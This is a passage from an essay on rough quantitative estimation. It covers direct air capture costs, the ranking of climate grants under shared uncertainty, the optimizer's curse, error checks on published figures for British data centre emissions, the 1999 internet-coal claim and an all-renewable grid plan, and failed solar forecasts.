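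*Voluntary demand for Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Johnstone, Probst and colleagues, 2026) counts 848 tonnes of direct air capture credits issued across the industry in 2025, down from 953 in 2024. The 2025 total is about as much CO2 as 42 Americans emit in a year. Buyers signed contracts for more than a million tonnes over the same two years. Most of that was for later delivery, so a gap between contracts and credits was to be expected, though Frontier's *Annual update 2025* reports that many of the removal companies it buys from delivered late or fell short.

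Low output raises the cost per tonne, because the owner pays for the equipment whether or not it captures anything. Herzog and colleagues cite capital costs that can reach $5,000 or more for each tonne of annual capacity. If the owner must recover 10% of that $5,000 every year, the equipment adds $500 to the cost of each tonne at full output and $1,250 at 40% output.

Prices are easier to find than costs. Climeworks was charging $1,500 a tonne in 2024. When its Mammoth plant opened, co-founder Jan Wurzbacher told reporters that the plant's cost was closer to $1,000 a tonne than to $100, according to Canary Media's *World’s largest direct air capture plant starts sucking CO2 from the sky*. *Carbon dioxide removal prices and the challenge of emissions trading system integration* (Meissner, Burke and Taschini, 2026) gives an average contract price of $908 for British suppliers, but its subsidy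 calculations imply about $820. The table compares these prices, which range from $820 to $1,500, with the three estimates, after adding roughly 40% to the estimates for US inflation since 2011 and 30% for inflation since 2018.

| Estimate | Original figure | In today's dollars | Recent prices as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| House and colleagues, 2011 | $1,000 | $1,400 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| APS, 2011 | $600 | $860 | 1.0 to 1.7 |
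| Carbon Engineering, 2018 | $94 to $232 | $120 to $300 | 2.7 to 12 |

Both of the 2011 estimates are within a factor of two of recent prices, and Carbon Engineering's estimate is well below those prices. The comparison is not entirely fair to Carbon Engineering, because Climeworks uses a different process in much smaller plants, and small first plants are usually expensive. Prices can also be lower than costs. Climeworks had to subsidise Orca, its earlier plant in Iceland, according to Latitude Media's *On the ground at Climeworks biggest DAC project*. Orca had also not reached its capacity of 4,000 tonnes a year, although Herzog and colleagues give that figure as the amount it removes.

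Stratos, a plant in Texas designed to capture up to 500,000 tonnes a year, will be a better test of Carbon Engineering's estimate. Occidental Petroleum, which bought Carbon Engineering in 2023, is building it with the company's technology. It was due to start at the end of 2024, but Hiar (2026), in *World's largest carbon removal plant to open at the end of 2026*, reports a two-year delay. Hiar compares Stratos with an existing plant capable of removing 36,000 tonnes a year. Like Stratos's 500,000 tonnes, that figure is a design capacity, in this case for a complete Mammoth, and it is about 27 times what Mammoth now removes.

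### Whether costs will fall as they did for solar panels

Optimists often reply that solar panels were once absurdly expensive as well. Nielsen notes that solar energy became about 100 times cheaper over four decades. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright observed a similar pattern in aircraft, whose cost fell by about 15% with each doubling of production. This percentage is called the learning rate, L. After n doublings of total output,

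cost = starting cost × (1 − L)ⁿ.

Suppose direct air capture now costs $1,000 a tonne and plants have removed 10,000 tonnes in total so far. Reaching a total of 10 Gt would take a millionfold increase, or about 20 doublings. The middle column of the table applies the learning rate to the whole cost, and the last column applies it to everything except $120 for energy, which stays fixed.

| Learning rate | Final cost if everything gets cheaper | Final cost if energy stays at $120 |
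|---|---|---|
| 20%, about the rate for solar panels | $12 | $130 |
| 15%, Wright's figure for aircraft | $39 | $150 |
| 10% | $120 | $230 |
| 1% | $820 | $840 |

Small differences in the learning rate have a large effect because the formula applies the rate 20 times. Learning rates of 1% and 20% give costs that differ by a factor of about 70. Treating energy separately shows that even progress as fast as solar's would leave the cost above $100, unless electricity became cheaper or plants became more efficient.

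Taylor and colleagues conclude that there is "no possible version of Moore's law", the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, for carbon removal. This must be right for energy, because a plant that uses eight times the minimum can never improve by more than a factor of eight. But their conclusion is about energy and materials, and the cost in money can fall for other reasons. Solar panels also have a physical limit on their efficiency, and their price fell mainly because factories learned to make them for less. The containers that Climeworks uses could in principle benefit from mass production in the same way. A plant like Stratos, which workers assemble on site, is more like a power station or a refinery.

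The evidence so far gives little support to the comparison with solar. Meissner and colleagues estimate an average learning rate of 1% for all long-lasting methods of carbon removal, and a negative rate for direct air capture, meaning that prices have risen as volumes have grown. Nuclear power has a strongly negative rate. The carbon removal rates are based on prices in contracts for future delivery, and only 37% of the contract data include a price. Early sellers may also have charged too little and then raised their prices, which would look like negative learning even if the technology was improving. The figures are therefore poor evidence that costs can't fall, but a good reason not to assume they will. Herzog and colleagues expect costs to rise as companies move beyond prototypes, before experience brings them down again. They consider the $100 to $200 a tonne in many climate models unrealistic,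 and point to studies with ranges such as $200 to $1,000.

ESG Today's *Climeworks Doubles CO2 Capture Performance at Iceland Carbon Removal Plant* reports that Climeworks has more than doubled the amount its upgraded equipment captures and halved the operating cost per tonne. These may be the same improvement, since doubling the output of a plant with fixed running costs halves the cost per tonne. The company's next generation of filter material lasts ten times as long in the laboratory, and Climeworks plans to test it at Mammoth from early 2027.

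Wurzbacher said in 2024 that future plants should approach $300 to $350 a tonne by 2030. Starting from $1,000, that would take about five doublings of the industry's total output at solar's learning rate, and more than ten at a rate of 10%. CDR.fyi (2026), which tracks the market, concludes from a survey that long-lasting removal in general is unlikely to reach $100 by 2030. If Stratos ran at full capacity, it would add more than five doublings in its first year. If Occidental then published the plant's costs, they would show whether Carbon Engineering's range was realistic.

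## Ranking options that share the same uncertainties

Nobody yet knows what direct air capture will cost at scale, and a donor who pays a charity to campaign for it knows even less about what the money will achieve. The campaign may not change any laws, and even if it does, the machines may not get cheaper. But to choose where to give, the donor only needs to know whether another charity would prevent more CO2 per dollar. That can be much easier to judge than how many tonnes each dollar prevents, because many of the errors in the estimates affect both charities alike.

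### How shared errors cancel

Suppose a traveller's figure for the CO2 that a plane emits per passenger-kilometre could be wrong by a factor of ten. She can't say with any confidence how much a flight from London to New York emits, but she can say that it emits about four times as much as a flight from London to Rome. It is about four times as long, and any error in her figure changes both results by the same factor. Her comparison can still be wrong if the flights differ in other ways. For instance, a short flight spends a larger share of its time climbing, which burns extra fuel.

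If options A and B both have lognormal distributions, the variance of the logarithm of their ratio is

Var(ln A − ln B) = σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB,

where σA and σB are the standard deviations of ln A and ln B, and ρ is the correlation between them. The last term has a plus sign when two inputs are multiplied and a minus sign here, so a correlation that makes a product less certain makes a ratio more certain.

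The table applies this to two options that are each uncertain by a factor of 60. The last column shows the chance that an option estimated to be ten times as good as the other really is better.

| Correlation between the errors | Error factor of the ratio | Chance that the option ahead by a factor of ten is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 330 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 60 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 6 | 98% |
| 0.99 | 1.8 | over 99.9% |

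If the options' errors are independent, comparing the options is harder than estimating either one. Comparing them is easier only when the correlation between their errors is above 0.5. At a correlation of 0.9, the options share an error factor of about 49, which cancels in the comparison. Each option also has its own error factor of about 3.7, and these two combine to give the factor of 6 in the table.

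A shared uncertainty also has to affect both options equally to cancel. If one option is uncertain by a factor of 60 and the other by a factor of 10, their ratio is still uncertain by a factor of 6, even with perfect correlation.

### The 3,000-fold uncertainty of a climate grant

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, uses this reasoning to choose climate grants. The fund described in Founders Pledge's *Climate Fund* granted $40 million in 2025. Ackva, Phelan and colleagues (2023) explain the method by listing four things that a donor can't know in advance:

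1. Whether someone else would have paid for the work anyway. The chance that the donation makes a difference might be 20% or 60%, a threefold range.
2. How much the work changes policy (tenfold).
3. How well the policy works in its own country (tenfold).
4. Whether the effects spread abroad or last for decades (tenfold).

Multiplying these gives an uncertainty of a factor of about 3,000. Ackva and colleagues argue that "we can still say reliable things about relative impact". A donor choosing between a charity promoting alternative proteins and one promoting cleaner cement may not know how often advocacy succeeds, but the same doubt applies to both. *How We Think about Expected Impact in Climate Philanthropy* (2023), the group's own edition of the essay, acknowledges in a footnote that many other uncertainties are not shared.

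The figure of 3,000 is too high, because Ackva and colleagues treat the four uncertainties as independent but multiply them instead of adding their logarithms in quadrature. When they posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader named Vasco pointed this out and calculated 63 instead. Ackva agreed that 3,000 was wrong but gave the correction as about 40, apparently confusing the 63 with another number in Vasco's comment. He said he had meant only to show how quickly uncertainties build up, and that realistic cases have seven or more of them. Seven independent tenfold uncertainties would combine to about 440.

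Even 63 may overstate the uncertainty. The threefold range in the first step runs from the lowest plausible value to the highest. If the tenfold ranges do too, 63 is the width of the whole range, and the error factor on either side of the middle is about 8, the square root of 63.

None of this weakens the argument about ranking, which depends on how much of the uncertainty the options share, not on its total size.

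### Carbon removal against geothermal power

To demonstrate the method, Ackva and colleagues compare two fictional organisations. Organisation A campaigns for direct air capture in Europe, and Organisation B supports a new kind of geothermal power in the United States that would draw heat from extremely hot rock deep underground. They score each organisation on seven attributes, express each score as a range of possible multipliers, and multiply the seven together in a simulation.

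| Attribute | A: carbon removal | B: geothermal | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses advocacy instead of direct work | Multiplier of 5 to 20 | Same | Cancels |
| Works by promoting innovation | Yes | Yes | Cancels |
| Technology | Direct air capture | Superhot rock | B better in over 90% of simulations |
| Region's capacity for innovation | EU | US, similar but less certain | Small |
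| Value if other climate efforts fail | 20th to 40th percentile | 60th to 80th percentile | Favours B |
| Strength of the organisation | Similar, slightly less certain | Similar | Small |
| Chance that nobody else would fund it | Slightly lower | Slightly higher, less certain | Slightly favours B |

The fifth attribute reflects Ackva and colleagues' preference for grants that do the most good in the futures where climate damage is worst. Direct air capture is expensive and would need a lot of international cooperation, which is likely to be scarce in those futures. Geothermal power runs day and night, so it would be especially valuable if wind and solar power hit limits.

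B's average score is about 33 times A's (123 versus 3.7), though Ackva and colleagues give the difference as about 40 times. B also scores higher in 91% of the simulations. The researchers conclude that several pieces of weak evidence can together support a fairly confident ranking.

The numbers give less support to that conclusion than they seem to. The technology attribute alone put B ahead in over 90% of simulations, so the other six added almost nothing to the confidence. Most of the ranking therefore rests on one model of how advocacy makes two immature technologies cheaper. A good deal of uncertainty also survives the cancellation. If B's typical lead were 33 times and the ratio were lognormal, a 91% chance of being ahead would mean that the ratio itself was uncertain by a factor of about 70. (B's median lead is probably smaller than 33 times, in which case the ratio is less uncertain.)

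The example is also easy because both organisations promote innovation. Founders Pledge chooses among six types of work, including converting coal plants in Asia and building conservative support for clean energy. A campaign in Washington and an engineering study in Beijing share fewer uncertainties, so less of the uncertainty should cancel when they are compared.

A donor can't tell from a ranking whether either option is worth funding. If advocacy hardly ever changes policy, the ranking stays the same but both grants are nearly worthless. A donor who could buy malaria nets or pay for CO2 removal instead needs the absolute figure.

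### Winning often and winning by a lot

Vasco's second objection was to the 91%. A donor who wants to prevent as much CO2 as possible should compare the options' expected values, or probability-weighted averages. The option that usually prevents more CO2 can have the lower expected value. Suppose one grant always prevents 2 tonnes per dollar, while another has a 91% chance of preventing 1 tonne and a 9% chance of preventing 100. The first grant prevents more 91% of the time, but the second prevents almost 10 tonnes per dollar on average.

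The donor should divide one option's average by the other's rather than average the ratio of the two. If two equally good options each have an independent error factor of 10, the average of A ÷ B is about 7, and so is the average of B ÷ A, which makes each option appear seven times better than the other. Dividing the averages gives the correct answer, 1. A shared multiplier still cancels, provided it is independent of everything else.

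Ackva replied that he had used the 91% only to show that a confident ranking is possible even when the absolute values are very uncertain. Vasco accepted that the two measures usually rank the same option first, as they do in the geothermal example. The measures are most likely to rank options differently when one is a long shot, and Ackva and colleagues say that B's high average comes partly from its potential for unusually large successes.

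Founders Pledge has a simpler ranking method for charities that work on long-term risks such as pandemics, and the same objection applies to it with more force. *How we use Elo ratings to evaluate long-term funding opportunities* describes how researchers pick the better charity in each pair and update the scores as if the charities had played a game of chess. A lead of 200 points counts as a tenfold difference in impact. But chess ratings measure how reliably one player beats another. A charity that was always 10% better than its rivals would win every comparison and earn the same rating as one that was always a thousand times better. Founders Pledge first tried rating these charities with multipliers like those in the climate example, but found that approach too uncertain and complex to depend on.

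### Why the best-looking option tends to disappoint

The option at the top of a ranking is usually there partly because it is good and partly because the estimator overrated it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this problem its name. In the paper's simplest case, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so whoever picks it should expect to be disappointed by that much.

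The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, though more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, when the true values are one standard deviation apart, the estimator picks the best option 73% of the time and overrates the chosen one by 0.54, rather than the 0.22 in the original paper. At three standard deviations, the estimator is right 98% of the time and the overestimate falls to 0.07.

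In order-of-magnitude estimates, these errors are multiplicative. If three equally good options each have an independent error factor of 10, the best-looking one will typically seem about 3 times better than it is. With 30 such options, it will seem about 17 times better. Shared errors don't add to this exaggeration, because they raise or lower every estimate together. With 30 options and an error factor of 60, the winner would be exaggerated about 160-fold if the errors were independent, but only about 5-fold if they correlated at 0.9.

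The exaggeration can change which option the donor should choose only when some estimates are more uncertain than others. In *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that donors should combine the estimate from a rough formula with what they already believe about how much good such projects usually do, and give rougher estimates less weight.

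Suppose most climate grants are within a factor of 10 of some typical value. A campaigner's calculation puts one grant at 30 times the typical value, with an error factor of 60. Better evidence puts another at 10 times, with an error factor of 3. On a logarithmic scale, the weight that each estimate deserves is

(ln 10)² ÷ [(ln 10)² + (ln k)²],

which is 0.24 for the first grant and 0.81 for the second. The best guesses then become 30^0.24 ≈ 2.3 times the typical value for the first and 10^0.81 ≈ 6.5 times for the second, so the ranking reverses.

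This adjustment is only as good as the starting belief, which is often also a guess. *My notes on why we can't take expected value estimates*, a summary of Karnofsky's essay, includes his warning that proper adjustments are usually too difficult to write as a formula. Some evaluators therefore give formulas a smaller role. Giving Green, which evaluates climate charities, uses cost-effectiveness models to test its assumptions as one part of a broader evaluation, according to *Giving Green's 2025 Top Climate Nonprofits Regranting Fund*.

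In the example from Founders Pledge, B's score is both higher and more uncertain, so this kind of adjustment would reduce its lead. If Ackva and colleagues' simulation already contains everything they believe about each option, including how often promising technologies fail, adjusting again would count the same doubts twice. But people are usually overconfident about their inputs, and Founders Pledge intends to compare dozens of grants at a time, which makes an overrated winner more likely.

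### Whether politics reordered the options

The method assumes that much of the political uncertainty affects all the options alike, and events since 2025 have tested this assumption. In the United States, the second Trump administration cut energy research budgets and staff and cancelled existing Department of Energy awards. *Robust to Risk* (Ackva, Yang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much four political risks reduce the expected value of American grants. The last row of the table multiplies together the shares of value that remain after each risk, which assumes that the risks are independent.

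| Risk | Reduction in value (range) | Better use of existing research funds | New laws to fund innovation | Easier permits for energy projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller regular budgets | 32% (12–61%) | Affected | Affected | – |
| Unproductive Congress | 43% (20–60%) | – | Affected | Affected |
| Loss of government staff | 30% (10–50%) | Affected | Affected | – |
| Cancelled awards | 30% (15–60%) | Affected | Affected | – |
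| Value remaining | | 33% | 19% | 57% |

The changes therefore affected some options more than others. Work on permits became about three times as valuable relative to work on new innovation laws. A shift of that size would reverse the order of two grants whose values had been within a factor of 3 of each other, but not two that had been 30 times apart. Even if B, the geothermal group, lost 81% of its value and A lost nothing, B's average would still be about six times A's.

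The technology mattered too. The president's budget request for 2026 would cut the office for efficiency and renewables by 74% and the nuclear office by 24%, leaving them with 26% and 76% of their money. The nuclear office's budget would therefore grow by a factor of about 3 relative to the renewables office's. Congress also ended most tax credits for wind, solar and electric cars but kept those for power sources that can run around the clock, such as nuclear and geothermal. Those changes would help B. The Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations would get no new money, so a grant that depended entirely on new money for that office would become worthless, even if it had previously ranked far ahead.

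Ackva and colleagues point out that a large drop in an option's expected value doesn't always change which option is best. They compare a certain $1 with a bet that pays $10 if a coin lands heads. If the bet instead pays only when a die shows 1 or 2, its expected value falls from $5 to $3.33, but someone who doesn't mind risk should still take it.

Founders Pledge did change its priorities, however. From late 2023 it shifted from funding particular neglected technologies towards protecting the whole system that supports them, including government staff and conservative groups that favour clean energy. It changed them again after the war between the United States and Iran in 2026. Founders Pledge's *$178M Over Six Years* (2026) reports that the group used a new version of its model to estimate how much money should shift to Europe, where the war had changed energy politics. The next round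 of grants, worth over $3.5 million, was its most focused on Europe so far, according to Founders Pledge's *Why We're Deploying $3M+ into European Climate Policy* (2026). The group's rankings therefore respond to events, but these decisions don't show whether the rankings are right, because the grants may take years or decades to affect emissions.

Correlated uncertainties also make it harder for a donor to spread risk. Before the 2024 election, Ackva and colleagues considered Europe a poor hedge against trouble in the United States, because right-wing populism threatened climate policy in both. They now think the main American risks, such as the loss of staff at the Department of Energy, are largely independent of what happens in Europe. This independence makes it harder to tell whether an American grant is better than a European one, but it gives donors a stronger reason to fund both.

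## Using rough estimates to check published figures

A rough estimate can also test a published figure. The checker calculates the same quantity by a different method, using independent inputs where possible. If the two results differ by a factor of ten or more, at least one is probably badly wrong. The error may be in the checker's estimate, so the calculation should be short enough for other people to repeat.

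### Emissions from British data centres

In its *Compute Evidence Annex* (2025), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) forecast that AI computing in Britain would emit between 0.025 and 0.142 million tonnes (Mt) of CO2 in 2035. That was less than 0.05% of the country's projected emissions. The upper figure went with a scenario in which AI data centres would need 11.2 GW of power. Josh Gabbatiss of the climate website Carbon Brief compared the two numbers in *CO2 from UK data centres could be ‘hundreds of times’ higher* (2026). If the data centres ran all year, the calculation would be

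11.2 GW × 8,760 hours ≈ 98 TWh

0.142 Mt ÷ 98 TWh ≈ 1.4 grams of CO2 per kWh.

DSIT's figure implies that the data centres' electricity would emit about 1.4 grams per kWh if they ran at full capacity. The government's aim for the whole grid in 2030 is 50 grams, about 35 times as much. Gas-fired power emits roughly 400 grams per kWh, so DSIT's figure could be right only if gas supplied less than 0.4% of the data centres' electricity. The government's plan for 2030 allows gas a share of up to 5%. Gabbatiss assumed that data centres would run at 90% of capacity, but this raises the result only to 1.6 grams, and running at 50% would raise it only to 2.9.

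He also found that Google and other companies had reported much higher emissions in planning applications for individual data centres than DSIT expected from all of them together.

DSIT deleted its assessment after Carbon Brief asked about it. The replacement, in DSIT's *Compute Evidence Annex* (2026), gives a range of 34 to 123 Mt. The new figure covers the ten years to 2035 and the old one covered a single year, so the roughly thousandfold difference between them overstates the increase. Spread over ten years, the new range is 3.4 to 12.3 Mt a year, which is 136 times the old figure at the low end and 87 times at the high end. Computer Weekly's *DSIT gets sums badly wrong on AI datacentre carbon footprint* (2026) also puts the increase at around 100 times. This comparison is still inexact because an average over the decade can differ from the figure for 2035, by which time DSIT expects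 emissions to be falling.

DSIT attributes the change to "new analysis", but a chart in the original document suggests a simpler explanation, a copying error. The chart's title covers 2025 to 2035, and its axis, in thousands (presumably of tonnes), runs up to 160,000, which would be 160 Mt. If the tallest bar stood for 142 Mt over ten years, whoever copied the result into the text dropped a factor of a thousand and treated a ten-year total as an annual one. The original range would have been 25 to 142 Mt, close to the corrected one. This is only an inference from the chart.

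The same calculation can test the new upper figure of 123 Mt. If AI capacity rose steadily from about 0.5 GW in 2025 to 11.2 GW in 2035, the data centres would use about 510 TWh over the decade, and their emissions would average about 240 grams per kWh. That seems high, but in this scenario Britain misses its climate target, and the total includes emissions from making the chips and constructing the buildings. The figure could still be too high by a factor of two, because this calculation is too rough to detect an error of that size.

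Gabbatiss also estimated that 11.2 GW of data centres would emit about 2 Mt a year if gas supplied 5% of their power. That is more than ten times DSIT's original upper figure. If gas supplied most of their power, they would emit over 30 Mt. His highest estimate, about 70 Mt, assumes a similar reliance on gas for 21.8 GW, which includes 20 GW of projects that the energy regulator Ofgem considers mature. Jordan O'Brien, who edits an industry trade magazine, accepts in *The Government got data centre emissions wrong* that DSIT's number was far too low. But he objects that "hundreds of times higher" describes a scenario, not a forecast, and that Ofgem's 20 GW is not limited to AI. Both objections are fair, and Gabbatiss acknowledges the second, but neither affects the check, which uses only the 11.2 GW and the government's target.

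CETEx (2026) calculates that even in its central case, emissions from data centres could cancel 70% of the savings expected from electrifying industry up to 2035.

DSIT's corrected document still has a water figure that fails the same kind of check. It projects that AI computing in Britain will consume 0.1 to 0.5 trillion cubic metres of water a year in 2035, mainly for cooling. The whole United Kingdom gets only about 0.28 trillion cubic metres of rain a year. Evaporating a litre of water takes about 0.65 kWh, so even using all the heat from 98 TWh of electricity to evaporate water would consume only 0.15 billion cubic metres. DSIT's range is roughly 700 to 3,000 times that. If the unit should have been litres, the range would be 0.1 to 0.5 billion cubic metres, which is at least plausible.

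### The internet and American coal

On 31 May 1999, *Forbes* published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming" by Peter Huber and Mark Mills. They estimated that the internet used 290 TWh a year, or 8% of American electricity, and that all computing used 13%. They thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would use half of the grid's power within a decade. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (1999) includes the article and Mills's arguments with his critics.

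Huber and Mills assumed that a PC with its accessories draws 1,000 W and that its owner is online for 12 hours a week, which they said comes to about 1,000 kWh a year. Those figures actually give 1,000 W × 12 hours × 52 weeks = 624 kWh. The 1,000 W was a bigger mistake, since a PC and monitor of the time used about 150 W.

Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reviewed each item in the longer report behind the article. Their *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA* (1999) cut the total from 295 TWh to 36 TWh, about an eighth of the original figure.

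| Item | Mills (TWh) | Berkeley Lab (TWh) | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes at large web companies | 72 | 5.5 | 19 kW each with cooling, not 250 kW |
| Web servers | 52 | 2.1 | Five websites per server, not one, and 0.3 kW each, not 1.5 kW |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 | A phone company's figure for electricity per minute of calls |
| Office PCs | 44 | 7.2 | 200 W with accessories, not 1,000 W |
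| Home PCs | 31 | 5.0 | 200 W, and 7 hours a week online, not 12 |
| Internet routers | 16 | 4.8 | 0.3 kW each, not 1 kW |
| Office network routers | 8 | 0.4 | 0.05 kW each, not 1 kW |
| Making the equipment | 29 | 6.0 | 300 kWh per PC, a fifth of Mills's figure |
| Total | 295 | 36 | |

Mills had assumed that an ordinary mainframe used about as much power as one of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and had counted websites as if each had its own machine. All eight items were too high, by factors of 3 to 25, so the errors could not offset each other. A habit of treating the largest equipment as typical would explain several of the errors. Mills was science adviser to the Greening Earth Society, which published the report and was an offshoot of a coal suppliers' association. The Environmental Protection Agency, which ran a programme to make computers more efficient, had asked for the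 Berkeley memo.

When Mills defended his work before Congress in February 2000, he called it a "reasonable order-of-magnitude estimate" and compared it to judging a stadium crowd by the hot dogs and soft drinks. *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'* (Koomey 2000) reprints the testimony with Koomey's replies. Mills's figure was too high by a factor of eight. That is within an order of magnitude, the usual standard for a rough answer, but the estimate was still too inaccurate to support his conclusion. The corrected figure was about 1% of American electricity, which gave utilities little reason to dig more coal.

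National electricity statistics offered another check. Mills told the energy analyst Amory Lovins that his model put computers at about 6% of American electricity use in 1995. If their share had reached 13% by 1998 while total sales grew by 2.1% a year, computers would have accounted for more than all of the growth, and all other uses combined would have shrunk by about 1.5% during an economic boom. Sales had grown faster, at 2.6% a year, in the decade before 1995, when few people used the internet. Koomey points out that growth on the scale Mills described should have been visible in these totals.

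The 8% figure spread anyway. Bryce reported in *Interactive Week* that George W. Bush had used it in a campaign speech on energy, and that it had appeared in reports by investment banks and gas companies. By then Koomey and his colleagues had completed a fuller study, which put all office, telephone and network equipment, including its manufacture, at about 3%, compared with Mills's 13%.

The forecast that the digital economy would use half the grid's power was further off. Data centres used about 2% of US electricity in 2010, according to NASEO (2026), the association of American state energy officials. Data centres are only part of the internet, but Koomey (2026) estimates in *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts* that computing of all kinds used only about 6% of the world's electricity in 2024.

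Koomey and Eric Masanet, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, later described four common errors in estimates of the internet's energy use. UC Santa Barbara's *Internet Energy Analysis Pitfalls* summarises them:

- Analysts oversimplify, for example by underestimating how much more efficient data centres will become.
- They assume that energy use rises in step with data traffic. A network uses most of its energy whether it is busy or not, much as a train uses nearly the same energy with twice the passengers.
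- They project too far ahead in an industry where forecasts are unreliable beyond a few years.
- They apply the growth of one part to the whole. Cloud companies' energy use grew quickly in the 2010s, but traditional data centres shrank at the same time.

Huber and Mills supported their forecast by noting that web traffic was doubling every three months, or growing sixteenfold a year. If electricity use had grown at the same rate, it would have risen from 36 TWh to 576 TWh in one year and to more than twice the country's electricity supply in two.

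These errors mostly lead to overestimates, and Koomey advises regulators not to repeat "amazing factoids" until they have analysed them independently. The British case shows why surprisingly low numbers need checking too. Past overestimates also don't prove that a new forecast is too high. American data centres used about 2% of the country's electricity in 2020 and 4.4% in 2023.

### Hydropower in an all-renewable grid

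In 2015 Mark Jacobson of Stanford University and three colleagues published a plan for running the whole American economy on wind, water and sunlight by the 2050s. Hydropower would fill gaps when the wind dropped and the sun went down. In *Evaluation of a proposal for reliable low-cost grid power* (2017), Clack, Qvist and colleagues pointed out that the plan's supporting data limited hydropower to 145 GW, while one of its charts showed output above 1,300 GW, nine times as much. They called this a modelling error that invalidated the results. Greentech Media's *Mark Jacobson Files $10M Lawsuit Over a Critique* compares the chart with the plan's installed hydropower capacity of 87.5 GW, a ratio of 15.

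Jacobson replied that the 1,300 GW figure was based on an assumption that engineers would add turbines to existing dams, so that the same water could produce more power for a shorter time. This doesn't break any law of physics. If 87.5 GW of turbines run at 48% of capacity on average, they generate about 370 TWh a year, which would last nearly 12 days if released at 1,300 GW. Someone who compared only the annual energy would therefore find nothing wrong.

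But the plan had not explained the extra turbines or included their cost, as Jacobson admitted in an email to Clack quoted in *Can the world run on clean power?* (Irfan, 2017). He considered the cost minor. Clack and colleagues doubted that dams could take so many turbines without major reconstruction, including new tunnels and pipes, and noted that environmental rules restrict how operators release water. Jacobson told Irfan, "To say that's a bad assumption, I would be OK with that", but he would not accept the word "error".

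Jacobson then reran the model without the extra hydropower turbines. *Simulation Demonstrating a 100% Stable Grid With 100% Wind, Water, and Solar* (Jacobson 2017) reports that energy would cost 10.4 cents per kWh without them, compared with 10.3 cents with them. If that is right, the turbines hardly affect the conclusion. But the new run covered Canada as well as the United States, and it replaced the missing hydropower partly with batteries able to deliver 1,000 GW, so the result depends on whether those batteries would be as cheap as he assumed.

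Jacobson sued Clack and the journal for defamation in 2017 and later dropped the case. The court ordered him to pay legal fees, and an appeals court affirmed the awards in February 2024, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Jacobson v. Clack* (2017). Neither side has changed its mind about the hydropower. Clack (2020) maintained that the plan contained "modeling errors and implausible assumptions".

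### Which errors a rough check detects

How often a check succeeds depends on its accuracy. For example, a checker whose estimate is good to within a factor of 3 might flag an error only when the published figure differs from it by at least a factor of 10.

| Error in the published figure | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | under 0.1% |
| Factor of 2 | 1% |
| Factor of 3 | 4% |
| Factor of 8 | 37% |
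| Factor of 30 | 95% |
| Factor of 100 | over 99.9% |

The check is therefore very good at finding confused units, a missing factor of a thousand or a total smaller than one of its parts, and it rarely flags a correct figure. It would have caught DSIT's error almost every time, but more often than not it would have missed the error in Mills's total, which Koomey and colleagues found by examining each input. Lowering the threshold to a factor of five would catch an error like Mills's about three-quarters of the time, but would also flag one or two correct figures in a hundred.

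Finding an error of a factor of two or three requires an exact comparison. The map-projection error that nearly halved Miller and Keith's figure for wind farms would almost certainly have passed a rough check. Clack and colleagues found a discrepancy of similar size in Jacobson's plan by comparing the plan's own numbers, without making any estimates. A chart showed consumers shifting up to 1,944 GW of demand to other times, but a table gave a maximum of 1,064 GW.

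A large ratio is also weaker evidence of an error when the published figure describes something nobody has built yet. Jacobson's original plan would store 515 TWh of heat underground, about 125,000 times as much as the largest existing store. That ratio is far bigger than the one for hydropower, but it does not reveal a mistake in the arithmetic, because the plan openly proposed such stores for nearly every American community. Nor does it show whether Americans could build them by the 2050s, or at what price.

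## When the form of the model is uncertain

A checker who uses the same formula as a published estimate will usually repeat any mistake in that formula, however good the checker's numbers are. Forecasts of solar power show how large such a mistake can be. In 2010 the world had about 40 GW of solar panels and was adding about 17 GW a year. Suppose a planner wanted to know the total at the end of 2025. If the yearly additions stayed constant, it would be

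40 + 15 × 17 ≈ 300 GW.

If the total grew by 30% a year instead, it would be

40 × 1.3¹⁵ ≈ 2,000 GW.

The actual total was roughly 2,900 GW counting the power of the panels themselves, or roughly 2,400 GW counting what they can deliver to the grid. The first projection was too low by a factor of 8 to 10, and the second by a factor of less than 1.5.

### Why a better figure for additions would not have helped

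The planner might have doubted the figure of 17 GW a year. Doubling it gives a total of 550 GW in 2025, and tripling it gives about 800 GW. To reach even 2,400 GW, additions would have had to average 157 GW a year, more than nine times what the industry was installing in 2010. Nobody would have considered that a reasonable estimate. Assuming a constant 157 GW a year would also have given the right total while missing the growth in additions, since companies installed only about 30 GW in 2011 but more than 500 GW in 2025.

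Adding an error factor makes the problem worse because it makes the planner look careful. If she gives her 300 GW an error factor of 2, the lognormal formula gives a chance of about 1 in 2.5 million of more than 2,400 GW. That is correct if additions stay constant and only their size is uncertain, but it leaves out the chance that additions will grow, as they did. Panels became cheaper as production grew, and people bought more at the lower prices.

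The choice of a 30% growth rate was also partly influenced by hindsight. Solar capacity had grown by roughly 40% a year in the decade before 2010, and continuing at that rate would have given 6,200 GW, more than twice the actual figure. Still, that error is much smaller than the error from assuming constant additions.

Professional forecasters made the same mistake as the planner. In a 2010 roadmap, the IEA envisaged 3,000 GW of solar panels in 2050, a total the world has almost reached 25 years early. The main scenarios in its annual outlooks were more cautious. For years they showed annual additions staying roughly level while actual additions kept rising. The IEA says these scenarios show where a given set of policies would lead and are not forecasts. That is a fair defence of any single outlook, but a weaker one of a long series that were all too low.

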